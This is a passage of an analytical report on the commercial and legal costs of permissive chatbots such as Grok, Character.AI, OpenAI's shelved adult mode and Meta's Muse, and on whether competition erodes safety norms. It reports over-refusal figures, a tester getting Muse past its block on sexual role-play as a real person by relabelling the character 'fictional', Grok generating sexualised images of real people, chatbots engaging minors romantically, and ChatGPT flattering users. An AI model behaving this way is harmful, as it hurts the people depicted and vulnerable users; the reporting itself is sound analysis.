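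The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what anyone can expect from the law on more contested content if the Commission cannot enforce it against child sexual abuse images.

The Commission works slowly. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and took 32 months to announce preliminary findings about scam adverts, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, the Grok case, which began in January 2026, would reach the same stage in September 2028.

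The Commission has already fined X €120 million ($137 million) under the DSA, but for breaking transparency rules, not for Grok's images. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported that the American government would join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine. X still submitted a plan for complying with the DSA, which the Commission approved in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). American support for Musk probably makes it harder for the Commission to impose a much larger fine, which could lead to a dispute between governments.

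Musk faces personal legal risk in France. In April he ignored a summons to answer prosecutors' questions about alleged algorithmic abuse and fraudulent extraction of data, among other matters, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The story also listed continuing investigations in Canada, Brazil and California. A criminal conviction could bring Musk a penalty that the company cannot take on for him, but prosecutors would have to prove much more than Ofcom would to impose a fine.

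The American lawsuits include proposed class actions, in which a few people ask a judge to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Claims that are small individually can become very expensive when combined. An award of $1,000 each to 100,000 people would cost the company $100 million.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make nude pictures of real people from ordinary photographs, began to apply in the first week of December 2026. The DSA regulates how platforms manage risks, whereas this ban targets the tools themselves, so it could also reach small apps with no social network attached. It is too new to have an enforcement record. It will be difficult to decide how the ban applies to a general image editor like Grok's, which can undress people but also has many harmless uses.

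### The warning to investors and the reserve

SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 20 May, lists Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as a risk. SpaceX wrote that these modes "may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", as PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reported. SpaceX warned that they could lead to lawsuits, enforcement and "limitations on our ability to distribute or monetize our products in certain jurisdictions".

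Companies write these warnings partly because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about. The warning shows that SpaceX's lawyers took the risk seriously, but not how much the company expected to lose.

SpaceX had set aside $530 million by December 2025 for potential losses in litigation, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026). A company subtracts a reserve like this from its profits before it pays anyone, because it thinks a loss is likely and can estimate the amount.

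By August the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX may have settled some cases or lowered its estimates, so the fall doesn't show that the claims about Grok had weakened. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists disputes over privacy, patents and other intellectual property alongside the deepfakes.

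Most of the images appeared after the end of December, which suggests that older disputes account for a good part of the $530 million reserve, so the whole sum should not be attributed to Spicy mode. But Grok could eventually cost more than its share of the reserve. SpaceX sets money aside only for losses that are "probable and reasonably estimable", and a fine from an investigation that has not produced findings may not meet that test yet.

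### App stores, payment companies and national blocks

App stores and payment companies can act much faster than a regulator, because they do not have to prove that anyone broke the law. In January American lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their stores. Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok, but the app remained available.

Removal from Apple's store would have hurt Grok, which had a much larger share of the chatbot market in apps than on the web. But Apple had reasons to hesitate. X has hundreds of millions of users, and Musk's companies were already suing Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT in its store, so removing a rival to ChatGPT could have helped their case. A small company would have had less protection against removal.

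Pressure from payment companies helped push Civitai, a site for AI-generated art, into banning fake images of real people in 2025. A site that can't take card payments loses income from all its customers, including those who never wanted the banned material, so it makes sense to give up a popular feature to keep its payment processor. The pressure is weaker on sellers whose customers will pay in cryptocurrency, though paying that way puts off many ordinary buyers.

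Governments can also cut off access. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and SpaceX has acknowledged in a filing that it lost access to some markets, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks were short, and neither country is among the richest markets for subscriptions, so the lost revenue was probably small. The blocks may still have made the company worry that larger countries would follow.

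In mid-January, X stopped Grok's public account from making revealing images of real people, after facing public anger, national blocks, demands to the app stores and the first investigations within about two weeks. It isn't possible to say which mattered most, but X gave in long before any regulator could have fined it.

### Business customers, advertisers and staff

Grok's reputation should matter most to businesses that would show its answers to their own customers. There is little direct evidence that this reputation has reduced sales. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* lists "weak enterprise adoption" among investors' concerns, but it briefly summarizes other reporting and gives no figure. Weak sales would not show that businesses objected to Grok's manner, because xAI also came late to the business market with a model that had started well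 behind OpenAI's.

Some very large customers were evidently willing to deal with the company. The Department of Defense signed its contract the same month as the "MechaHitler" replies, and Google and Anthropic rent computing power from SpaceX even though they compete with Grok. None of these deals puts the customer's name on what Grok tells the public. A bank that used Grok to answer account holders' questions would face more risk.

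The effect on advertisers is also hard to measure. Many had left X after Musk bought it in 2022, before Grok existed. SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, took in about as much revenue in the first quarter of 2026 as in an average quarter of 2025, so a large boycott over the images probably didn't happen. Growth in subscriptions or data sales could have hidden a smaller loss of advertising.

Departures from xAI are better documented than their causes. *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that SpaceX's prospectus omitted the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the February merger. The group evidently thought investors would care. But people leave after a merger for many reasons, including new managers and newly valuable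 shares, so the complaint is not evidence that Grok's image made the co-founders leave. The engineers who reportedly left after xAI assigned them to its companion Ani are a clearer example of staff lost because of the product.

Devin Kim has also filed a lawsuit alleging dismissal for raising safety concerns. No court has tested the allegation yet. If it is true, the company lost an employee's work, and colleagues who saw the punishment will be slower to raise concerns themselves. A lack of warnings was not the problem with the image tools, though, because X's safety teams had warned managers about them repeatedly.

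### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, one of the best-known companion chatbots, lets people talk to invented characters. It sold entertainment and companionship and put little emphasis on refusing few requests, so its history is more relevant to companions like Ani than to edgy marketing in general. It is also the largest company in this part of the market to fail after a series of safety lawsuits.

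Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The family of a user who killed himself after talking to one of its chatbots later sued. Other families said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character.AI, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Kentucky's attorney general also sued, in a *Complaint* that names the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

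Character.AI explained its bankruptcy slightly differently to users and to the court. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users about "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", listing legal problems first. In court, the company started with its high costs and said that these, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Koebler writes that the company described the business in its filings as unsustainable even without the legal problems.

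According to published figures, Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits, a combined average of about $9.5 million a month. Even with record revenue every month, it would have lost about $4.2 million a month before legal fees. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

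Legal bills alone did not ruin Character.AI. The lawsuits could have done more harm by deterring investors, whom the company needed to cover its losses, because few investors want their money to go on damages of unknown size. OpenAI and Anthropic have also lost a great deal of money but have kept finding investors. The restriction on under-18s may also have cost Character.AI revenue, though it had been unable to cover its computing costs long before that. The business would probably have needed rescuing even without the safety lawsuits, which made a rescue less likely.

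Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had bid more than $32 million for its platform. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Together the bids equal about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. A court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

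IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reported that a coalition of 42 attorneys general had asked the court to block the sale of Character.AI users' chat histories, including those from 2.1 million minors' accounts. Character.AI said on 2 December that the buyer would not receive any under-18s' accounts.

The bankruptcy is a weaker warning to other companies than it looks. The founders had already left for Google in 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion that also paid off investors. If the court approves the sale, the platform will continue under a new owner, and buyers in this kind of sale can usually avoid taking on the old company's debts. Families with claims against Character.AI would then have to compete with its other creditors for what is left. Kentucky is suing the founders personally, which would be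 one way around this problem if it succeeds.

### What the law reaches

Most of these cases concern images of real people or harm to children. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

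Written erotica about invented adults is generally legal in these countries. Britain's Online Safety Act requires effective age checks for pornographic pictures and videos, but not for text-only material. Much of what people make in private with a permissive model is therefore legal, although the company may not know whether a face in a picture is invented or belongs to a real person.

Rudeness carries much less legal risk. In most democracies, a chatbot can swear at its users or tell cruel jokes without breaking the law. Political slant is also mostly lawful, and the American order on "woke" AI affects only what federal agencies buy. But some governments punish particular kinds of speech. Turkey opened its criminal investigation after Grok insulted the president, and denying the Holocaust is a crime in France.

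The legal cost of helping with dangerous tasks is harder to estimate. A victim could sue a developer whose model had helped an attacker, but would have to show that the model's answer made a difference, which is difficult if the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. The main proceedings against Grok's maker do not concern such help. A company could therefore take this serious risk for years without paying anything, then face an enormous claim after a disaster.

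Sexual images carry the greatest legal risk, and they also seem to have increased Grok's use far more than its jokes did. A company could avoid most of that risk by limiting its model's edginess to rudeness, but rudeness alone had not made Grok popular.

### Is the expected penalty large enough?

An expected penalty deters a company less the longer it can put off paying. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fine in three years, and the company values money at 10% a year because it could invest it in the meantime. Then

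expected cost today = 0.5 × fine ÷ 1.1³.

This comes to about 38 cents for every dollar of the fine. The table applies this rate to several possible fines for Grok's images. It uses the AI division's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion and SpaceX's third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, multiplied by four to give an annual figure (Williams, 2026, *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla*).

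| Possible fine | Size | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|
| As large as X's earlier EU fine | $137m | $51m |
| EU maximum, on the AI division's revenue | $192m | $72m |
| UK maximum, on the AI division's revenue | $320m | $120m |
| EU maximum, on all SpaceX's revenue | $3.5bn | $1.3bn |
| UK maximum, on all SpaceX's revenue | $5.8bn | $2.2bn |

The 50% chance is a guess, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. But in this calculation, which revenue is counted matters more than the delay. Waiting three years reduces the cost by only a quarter, while counting all of SpaceX's revenue makes the maximum about 18 times larger. Delay can even increase a fine, because the limit rises with the company's revenue. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was 161% higher than a year earlier.

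The closest published figure to a gain from Grok is the $365 million rise in revenue from X and Grok subscriptions in 2025. Nobody knows how much of that came from looser limits. If a quarter did, the gain was about $91 million a year before the cost of running the model. A fine like X's last one would not outweigh one year's gain. Maximum fines from both regulators, calculated on the AI division's revenue, would have an expected cost of $192 million, or about two years' gain. If both regulators calculated them on all of SpaceX's revenue, the expected cost would be nearly 40 years' gain.

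Lawsuits could add a good deal to this. If half of the $354 million reserve, which is for losses SpaceX considers probable, were for Grok's images, that would add another $177 million. The image tools may well have cost more than they earned. But the company gained the new users straight away, while any fines will come years later. It could show those users to investors before its share sale, which raised $75 billion just over three weeks after it filed its warnings about Spicy mode.

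SpaceX's third-quarter profit was $4.4 billion, so the whole reserve amounts to about a week's profit. SpaceX can therefore fight each case to the end, while a company like Character.AI may run out of money first. The penalties still matter because even a rich company has no reason to keep a feature that loses money.

The company's actions are consistent with these incentives. It gave up public images of real people in revealing clothes, which carried most of the legal risk and were a tiny part of what Grok produced. It was much slower to restrict private use. In March, with investigations open in several countries, Musk said that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine". In the United States, children under 17 may see R-rated films only with an adult. But subscribers complained of much tighter limits on videos in May, the month of the prospectus and the new US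 removal rules. Either may have prompted the limits, but the company could also have been trying to save computing power.

Deterrence is weakest for small companies based abroad. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee in a letter that it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only two providers had paid, for a combined £135,000, or about 2% of the total. Ofcom is still pursuing the rest, and it expects larger firms to be more likely to pay because they usually have property in Britain that it can seize.

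Some providers have deliberately based themselves where their owners are hard to identify. Others can block British visitors after being fined, which ends the breach, and Ofcom cannot then ask a court for further measures solely because the fine is unpaid. Griffiths suggests that Parliament could let Ofcom seek to block a site, or cut off its British income, for not paying a fine. This would give a small seller of nude deepfakes more reason to take a fine seriously, but only if it wanted to keep its British customers.

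## Do the large developers loosen their rules when a rival does?

Grok's rivals could see both its growth and its legal trouble. If competition leads developers to loosen their rules, some of these rivals should have done so to keep users from leaving. OpenAI seemed about to in October 2025, when it promised to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, but it shelved the plan five months later.

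### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI had largely banned sexual material from ChatGPT since the chatbot's launch in 2022. In August 2025, a month after xAI released Ani, Altman was still citing a "sexbot avatar" as the kind of product that would conflict with OpenAI's mission.

In mid-October Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. When critics objected, he answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films. O'Brien noted that the announcement came a day after California's governor vetoed a bill that would have kept minors away from chatbots likely to have sexual conversations with them. According to TechSpot, Altman also said that adult mode would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. This makes his two statements easier to reconcile, since a chatbot that writes an erotic story on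 request is a different product from one that plays a jealous cartoon girlfriend, though people can get attached to either.

OpenAI missed the December date for adult mode and then aimed for the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the launch again to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", a spokesperson said, as reported by Android Authority (2026). Later that month OpenAI told the Financial Times that the project was on hold indefinitely. It wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

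Most accounts of what went wrong rely on that one Financial Times story, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They describe several problems.

One was age checks. OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age, and it mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. With 100 million users under 18 each week, the software would have misclassified 12 million children. Even if only 1% of them had sought erotica, OpenAI would have served it to 120,000 children a week. OpenAI could have set the software to classify more users as minors, but that would have shut out more adults. It could also have required an identity document from everyone who wanted erotica. This would have put off some customers but prevented most of the errors, so the age checks alone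 probably did not stop the project.

OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and training them to produce it was harder than the company expected. When trained on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Anthropic had a similar experience when it loosened Claude Gov's restrictions. Sellers of uncensored models avoid this problem because they don't try to keep limits on related content.

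OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed adult mode. They worried about unhealthy attachment, and one warned that the company might create a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In one, the family of Adam Raine, who was 16, alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. Some employees also questioned whether adult mode served OpenAI's mission.

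Finally, some investors thought the feature had a "relatively small upside". A rough calculation supports them. O'Brien cites Qian's count of about 29 million active users of chatbots made for romance or sex. If OpenAI had won all of them and one in eight had paid, as at Replika, 3.6 million subscribers at $20 a month would have brought in about $870 million a year. That would have added a little over 4% to OpenAI's annualised revenue, which had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. The estimate leaves out people who already used ChatGPT for free and might have paid for erotica, but it also assumes that OpenAI would have taken every customer from its specialised rivals.

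By September 2026, OpenAI had still not launched adult mode or given a launch date, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). In August, OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on sexual content, violence and self-harm. This version is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user, as Elgan (2026) reported in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. OpenAI would also need to separate teenagers from adults before offering erotica, so the teen version could be a step towards adult mode. However, Common Sense Media found that the teen version's protections did not work as advertised, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

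### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had missed its December date before the Grok scandal peaked in January, so the project was already in some difficulty. The scandal may still help explain the hold, which came after it. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that the scandal "spooked" investors, and it probably made them less patient with the late project.

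Lawsuits must have mattered too. Altman made his promise even though the Raine family had already sued, but more cases followed. In the week of the hold, OpenAI told investors that these lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

The turn to business customers also explains why OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, in the same week. The other accounts do not explain this, because Sora was not an erotic product and closing it did nothing to prevent unhealthy attachment. Sora used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it brought in, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on coding, agents and a "super app" for work. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026) connects this to growing competition from Anthropic and Google. If that is right, competition made OpenAI more restrained, because the rivals it feared most were winning customers with better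 tools for work.

The safety problems were real, but a company that expected a large profit might have spent another year on them. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) likewise describes investors weighing the risks against a small benefit. The most likely explanation is therefore that making adult mode safe was expensive and OpenAI did not think it was worth it. Restraint for that reason is less durable than restraint on principle, because a cheaper way to check ages, or slower growth in sales to businesses, could revive the project.

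### The rules OpenAI did change

The idea behind OpenAI's adult mode predates Ani, xAI's sexual chatbot. In May 2024, OpenAI said in the first version of its Model Spec that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual material in age-appropriate settings. By then, xAI had launched a rude chatbot but not a sexual one.

OpenAI rewrote the document in February 2025. The new version embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, even on controversial subjects. Models were to discuss such subjects from several perspectives, without lecturing users or steering them towards an opinion. OpenAI also wrote that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode". Erotica stayed off by default, with exceptions for contexts such as creative writing, and OpenAI kept absolute limits on sexual content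 involving minors and on help with weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI also removed some of the warnings that ChatGPT attached to users' messages.

The timing made people suspicious because Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and his allies had long accused AI companies of censoring conservatives. OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the new administration and said the change reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control. The May 2024 document gives some support for that explanation on sexual content, but less on political subjects, where the emphasis on intellectual freedom was new.

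In March 2025 OpenAI also relaxed its rules for images. For example, ChatGPT could now depict public figures unless they had opted out. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company was moving from blanket refusals to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real harm. That August OpenAI began training its models to give safe completions in place of some refusals.

### Meta's chatbots

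Meta is the clearest example of a large company that loosened its rules to hold people's attention. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had pushed staff to make the company's chatbots less cautious. Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Zuckerberg reportedly said he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

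In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe sexual acts to a child during role-play. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, said the examples about children were errors, and removed them after Reuters asked. Senators demanded an investigation. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers.

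Meta tightened its rules for teenagers but kept a looser policy for adults. On 8 September 2026 it launched Muse, an assistant that can act on a user's behalf, such as by sending invitations (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026)). Meta advertises it as "Private, Safe, and Secure" in *Introducing Muse* (2026). A second agent, Sentinel, decides whether to allow each action, block it or ask the user. These protections mainly cover privacy and what Muse does to a user's accounts and data, and have little to do with what it says. By October, Muse was having sexual conversations with adults.

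Vanniall, an adult performer, tested Muse by posing as a fan who wanted to practise meeting her at a convention. She asked it to play her as someone who never says no. Muse refused twice, explaining the second time that it could not infer from her professional work what she would consent to in private. But it then offered a "fictional" version who was otherwise identical to her (Cole, *'No One Is Like This'*, 2026). The character went along with every advance, including sex on the convention floor. Vanniall had recently fought off a drunken fan at a real convention. Cole got a similar result in her own test (*Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)*, 2026).

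Muse evidently had a safeguard against sexual role-play as a real person, but changing the name was enough to get around it. Two testers are too few to show how often this happens, but neither needed technical skill, so ordinary users could probably do the same.

Performers also complained that Meta restricts their Instagram accounts for much milder material. The difference makes commercial sense, because advertisers and other users can see public posts but not private chats.

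Meta can back down quickly when a public feature draws protest. In July 2026 it let people make AI images from public Instagram accounts unless the owners had opted out. Actors, their union and a large talent agency protested, and Meta withdrew the feature within three days (Stan, 2026, *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*).

### Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI, ruled out erotica nine days after Altman promised it. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," he said, adding that other companies would build it. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it might have profited from adult mode anyway. Microsoft did loosen the tone of its Copilot assistant the day Suleyman spoke, introducing "Real Talk", an optional style in which Copilot challenges users more.

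Google's rules for generative AI ban material made for pornography or sexual gratification, with exceptions for purposes such as education and art. But Google gave developers more freedom in September 2024, when it stopped applying its adjustable filters by default to new Gemini models used through its API. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined political questions that its rivals had begun to answer.

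Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chats. The same revision loosened its rules on politics, replacing a broad ban on campaign and lobbying material with a ban on only deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Anthropic had already been reducing unnecessary refusals. In February 2025 it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer of them than its predecessor.

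### Who moved, and when

| Date | Developer | Change | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | xAI | Launches Grok as "rebellious" | Tone | Looser |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Says it is exploring sexual material for adults | Sexual content | No change yet |
| September 2024 | Google | Stops applying adjustable filters by default for developers | Several | Looser |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Adds "intellectual freedom" to the Model Spec | Political subjects, over-refusal | Looser |
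| February 2025 | Anthropic | Cuts unnecessary refusals by 45% | Over-refusal | Looser |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Relaxes rules for pictures | Over-refusal, public figures | Looser |
| April 2025 | Meta | Releases Llama 4, which refuses fewer political questions | Slant, over-refusal | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | xAI | Releases Ani and Spicy mode | Sexual content | Looser |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Offers a "Cynic" personality | Tone | Looser |
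| August 2025 | Meta | Bars romantic chat with teenagers | Sexual content | Stricter |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows its ban on campaign material | Political subjects | Looser |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Promises erotica for adults | Sexual content | Looser (never launched) |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | Rules out erotica, adds "Real Talk" | Sexual content, tone | Unchanged on sex, looser on tone |
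| January 2026 | xAI | Limits revealing images of real people | Sexual content | Stricter |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Puts adult mode on hold | Sexual content | Unchanged |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Blocks almost all biology requests on Fable 5 | Dangerous tasks | Stricter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Launches ChatGPT for Teens | Sexual content, self-harm | Stricter for minors |
| September 2026 | Meta | Launches Muse, which has sexual chats with adults | Sexual content | Looser |

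The dates give only a rough picture because companies don't announce every change. A developer can rewrite a system prompt without telling anyone, and Meta's rules on romantic chat became public only because somebody leaked them.

On political subjects, the timing fits a response to Washington better than a response to Grok. All three changes, by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, came within about eight months of Trump's inauguration, while Grok had been on sale as an "anti-woke" chatbot for more than a year before any of them. In the weeks before the inauguration, Meta also ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech, and Zuckerberg called the election a "cultural tipping point". This doesn't prove why any particular company acted. The even-handedness tests that OpenAI and Anthropic later published could have been meant for officials, customers or both.

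Politics is a poor explanation for the changes on sexual content, since the same administration signed the law against nonconsensual intimate images.

Better technology accounts for much of the reduction in over-refusals. Developers would want more accurate safeguards even if Grok did not exist, because mistaken refusals annoy paying customers. If better technology is responsible, a model should refuse fewer harmless requests without helping with more harmful ones. If the company has simply become more permissive, the model should also help with more harmful requests. Anthropic's rewritten biology classifier fits the technological explanation, as it let through far more health questions while still blocking virology.

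But whether adults should have erotica is a choice about what to sell, which accuracy cannot settle. Accuracy did not make that choice easy to carry out either, as the difficulties with adult mode showed.

### What imitation would look like

Several companies can loosen their rules in the same year because they face the same customers or the same president. The evidence that one copied another would be stronger if the second company had no earlier plan to loosen its rules, if it changed the same kind of rule soon after its rival did, and if its staff gave the rival as a reason. If copying is the cause, companies that compete with the rival for customers should also loosen their rules more than companies that don't.

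OpenAI's adult mode passes only part of this test. It concerned the same kind of content as Ani and came three months later, but OpenAI had been considering the idea for more than a year. Ani may have made the plan more urgent, but no published internal message shows that it did.

The evidence on slant is a little better, because Meta compared Llama 4's political lean with Grok's when it released the model. Meta also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous model. These claims show that Meta wanted to look less biased. But it had been moving in the same direction on Facebook for political reasons, so it may have used the comparison with Grok to promote a decision it had already made.

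Tone is the easiest thing to copy from a rival. ChatGPT's "Cynic" and Microsoft's "Real Talk" both arrived about two years after Grok. Both are optional, like Grok's own modes, but much milder than its "Unhinged" mode. Offering a choice of tones was also one way for OpenAI to answer complaints about an April 2025 update, which it had to withdraw because it made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

The pattern across companies is more informative than any single date, and it suggests that a company's customers matter more than its rivals' behaviour. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios in March that OpenAI "and all of its competitors" would be unable to sell erotic AI, and that smaller firms would take the market. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, which all depend heavily on business customers, have behaved as she predicted. Meta has not. It earns nearly all its money from advertising to consumers,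 so it has more to gain from people's time and fewer corporate clients to lose. If developers were mainly imitating their rivals, Google should have loosened its rules too, since Gemini competes with Grok for the same users.

The report about Zuckerberg is therefore the strongest evidence that fear of competition loosened a large developer's rules. But the companies he reportedly mentioned were Snapchat and TikTok, and he was worried about missing the next popular product. He could not have been copying xAI's companion, because xAI had not yet released one.

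## Does this competition erode safety norms across the industry?

After Grok appeared, its rivals relaxed some of their rules, but a company can do that without abandoning a safety norm. Safety norms are practices that leading developers expect of one another even where no law requires them. They include testing a model before release and four other practices that outsiders can check, but they have never included politeness.

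| Norm | What erosion would look like |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Shorter tests, or releases despite bad results |
| Publishing a safety framework and test reports | Late, missing or vaguer documents |
| Refusing help with weapons and cyberattacks | Models that give such help more often |
| Protecting minors | Sexual content or adult companions within children's reach |
| Not imitating real people sexually | Tools that undress or impersonate people |

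A safety framework is a developer's published plan for measuring its models' dangerous abilities and deciding what to do about them. "Unfiltered" models erode safety norms across the industry only if other companies lower their own standards in response.

### How a race could lower standards

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how much each team minds a rival's success, which ranges from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (it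 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 both start at a safety level of 0.9, and capability ranges from 0 to 1. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.9 points. The cut also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 points. The team therefore makes the cut, and its rival does the same. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss.

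If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the general result is

risk of disaster = 1 − range of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or zero if this is negative. A wide range of capability means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table uses a range of 1 and adds the results for teams that know more.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
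|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and more enmity between them both increase the danger, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowing how the teams compare. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader takes risks when it knows that a rival is close behind.

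The race model fits edgy marketing badly. In the model, a team skips precautions because they slow it down, but letting a chatbot swear doesn't bring a company closer to building the first very powerful AI. Looser limits might help indirectly by bringing in users and money for computing power. But Grok's surge in users in early 2026 hardly changed its division's revenue. The model also has a single winner, while chatbot companies can share a market for years.

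People seem to take risks when they fear losing a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and more money immediately, but built up a risk to the player of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from people's taste for risk. The participants had no lawyers, regulators or customers, so real companies may behave more cautiously.

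### What allows rivals to stay careful

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes falling safety standards as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all companies be careful but each expects to gain by being careless. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote it.

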